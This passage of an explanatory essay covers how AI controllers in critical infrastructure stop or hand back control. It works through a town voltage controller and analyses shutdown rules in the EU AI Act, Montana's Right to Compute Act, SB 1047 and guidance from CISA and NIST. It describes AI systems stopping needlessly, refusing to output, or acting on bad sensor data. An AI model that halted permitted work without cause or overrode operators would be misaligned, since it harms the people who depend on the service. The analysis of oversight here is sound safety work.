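| Missing | A sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller's score stays high, and it keeps raising a voltage that is already too high. | A relay with its own sensor, which acts whatever the score |
| Wrong | Wildfire smoke dims the solar panels. The score falls at all 40 substations, and they stop together although the settings were still good. | A transfer to the regulators in small groups, which a supervisor can pause |
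| Mistimed | The controller stops after raising one transformer and before lowering another that works with it. | A rule to finish or undo linked steps before stopping |
| Ended too soon | The controller resumes while an engineer is switching equipment by hand, and their commands conflict. | A restart only after the engineer confirms |

In three of the four rows, no component has broken. STPA is particularly useful for such cases, which an analysis of component failures can overlook. Much of the trouble with Virginia's data centres in 2024 also happened without any component breaking.

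STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the town can't use it to decide whether to spend its money on a better relay or another engineer. Its results also depend on who appears in the diagram. If analysts of a robotaxi service left out the fire department, a car that waited at a dark junction would look safe.

### Rules for the voltage controller

The operator can now write down what the controller may do in each condition. The figures below are invented, and a real operator would derive them from its own measurements.

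| Condition | What the controller may do | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | Adjust equipment within fixed voltage limits | The network's managers, who choose a threshold within the developer's range | Review every three months |
| Low scores at one or two substations | Hold the last settings there, then hand over to the regulators | The controller, which notifies the engineer on shift | 5 minutes at sunset, 25 at midday |
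| Low scores at ten or more | Continue where scores allow, and hand over the rest in small groups | The shift supervisor, who may lower the threshold to the bottom of the range | 4 hours, unless a second manager agrees to extend it |
| No link to the control room | Hand over to the regulators | A timer at each substation | After 2 minutes, until an engineer confirms the link |
| Voltage beyond the fixed limit | Nothing: a relay disconnects the equipment | Protection engineers, in advance | A fraction of a second, with no override |
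| Signs of tampering | Nothing: staff disconnect it | Any engineer may disconnect it, but only the security manager may reconnect it | Until an inspection ends, with a staffing review after 24 hours |
| Restart after a blackout | Recommend each step | The supervisor, who approves each step | Until normal supply returns |

The time limits for holding the last settings depend on how fast the voltage can drift. If the voltage is 3 percentage points from the edge of the safe range, the old settings are safe for six minutes at sunset, when it can drift by 0.5 points a minute, and for thirty minutes at midday, when it can drift by 0.1. The limits in the table are these times minus a margin. The developer could not work them out without data from the town.

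The easier it is to observe and undo an error, the wider the range within which an operator can safely adjust the threshold. Even in a storm, when the score is least reliable, the supervisor can lower the threshold, check the result on a voltmeter within a minute, and reverse it. A hospital that lowered its threshold might wait weeks to learn that the system had missed a case of pneumonia.

Signs of tampering should prompt a staffing review because manual operation is hard to sustain. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The regulators give the town some help, but a week-long inspection could still exhaust its engineers. If that is a risk, the town needs an agreement with a neighbouring network before the controller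 goes into service.

### Who decides under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives both developers ("providers") and operators ("deployers") a role in human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The developer can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

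The last requirement assumes that a safe state exists. The voltage controller has one as long as the regulators work. A stop button would not be enough for an AI system with no fallback, yet Article 14 does not mention fallbacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closer, since it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in themselves and their surroundings. It adds that redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans", which makes these plans optional. The developer must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not mention its refusal rate.

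Article 14 is also clearer about switching an AI system off than about keeping one on. A hospital could argue that a refusal is an output, so its staff must be able to override it. But a doctor who overrides a refusal still has no label, so the power to override helps less here than it does with a wrong label, which is easy to reverse.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them. The new date for critical infrastructure, among other uses, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Sharma and Pursiainen add that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. They find more detail in voluntary technical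 standards, including ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), which covers how a system should transfer control and react to uncertainty.

### Montana's missing shutdown rule

Montana came close to adopting a law that dealt directly with harmful stops. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required operators of critical infrastructure fully or partly controlled by AI to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. When carrying out a full shutdown, operators would have had to consider the disruption it might cause. They would also have had to test a fallback and review their plan every year, to ensure that the facility could keep running without the AI.

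None of those duties survived. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested a committee amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy", as the Montana Legislature's marked-up text shows. The governor signed the final version on 16 April. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* still lists it under a heading about "requiring shutdowns", which describes the original bill, not the law.

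Montana's law, as enacted, requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The law does not require a fallback or a test. It also applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and its list of definitions does not explain that term. An operator could comply with a policy that never mentions what happens when the AI stops.

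The rest of the law requires state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing to serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest. The final law lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a future shutdown rule could still be lawful, but its supporters would have to argue that shutdown is a compelling interest without the law listing it as one.

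### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have left developers to decide when to stop a system. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with some models adapted from them. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any versions under its control, and to describe the conditions in which it would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

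The bill recognised that stopping could be dangerous, and would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But a developer may not know that a hospital uses its model to sort emergency calls, let alone whether the hospital has enough staff to do without it that night. The clause did not require operators to tell the developer any of this or to keep a fallback ready. However, only the developer can stop every copy it controls at once, which may be necessary if the model itself is dangerous.

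The early Montana bill and SB 1047 could have worked together. The developer would have been able to stop the model, and each operator would have had to show that its service could keep running without it.

### Official guidance for industrial control

The guide from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary, but it comes closer to the argument for operator authority than any of these laws. The agencies advise owners and operators of critical infrastructure to set the thresholds at which control returns to equipment without AI. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and want AI to fail "gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Staff should update their emergency procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

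The guide lists needless stops as a risk because false alarms can cause downtime, distract staff and lead to further mistakes. It also recommends limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The voltage controller acts every minute, so approving each change would keep an engineer busy all day. Fixed limits and the independent relay would probably protect the town better than an engineer who has to approve hundreds of changes per shift.

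*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) announced that NIST would write a profile of its risk management framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It lists "graceful degradation" and "fail-safe operation" among the sector's strict requirements. The two can conflict, since a system that degrades gracefully keeps working with reduced performance, while a fail-safe one stops. The profile is also meant to help operators explain their requirements to developers, which for the town's controller would include the five-minute limit at sunset.
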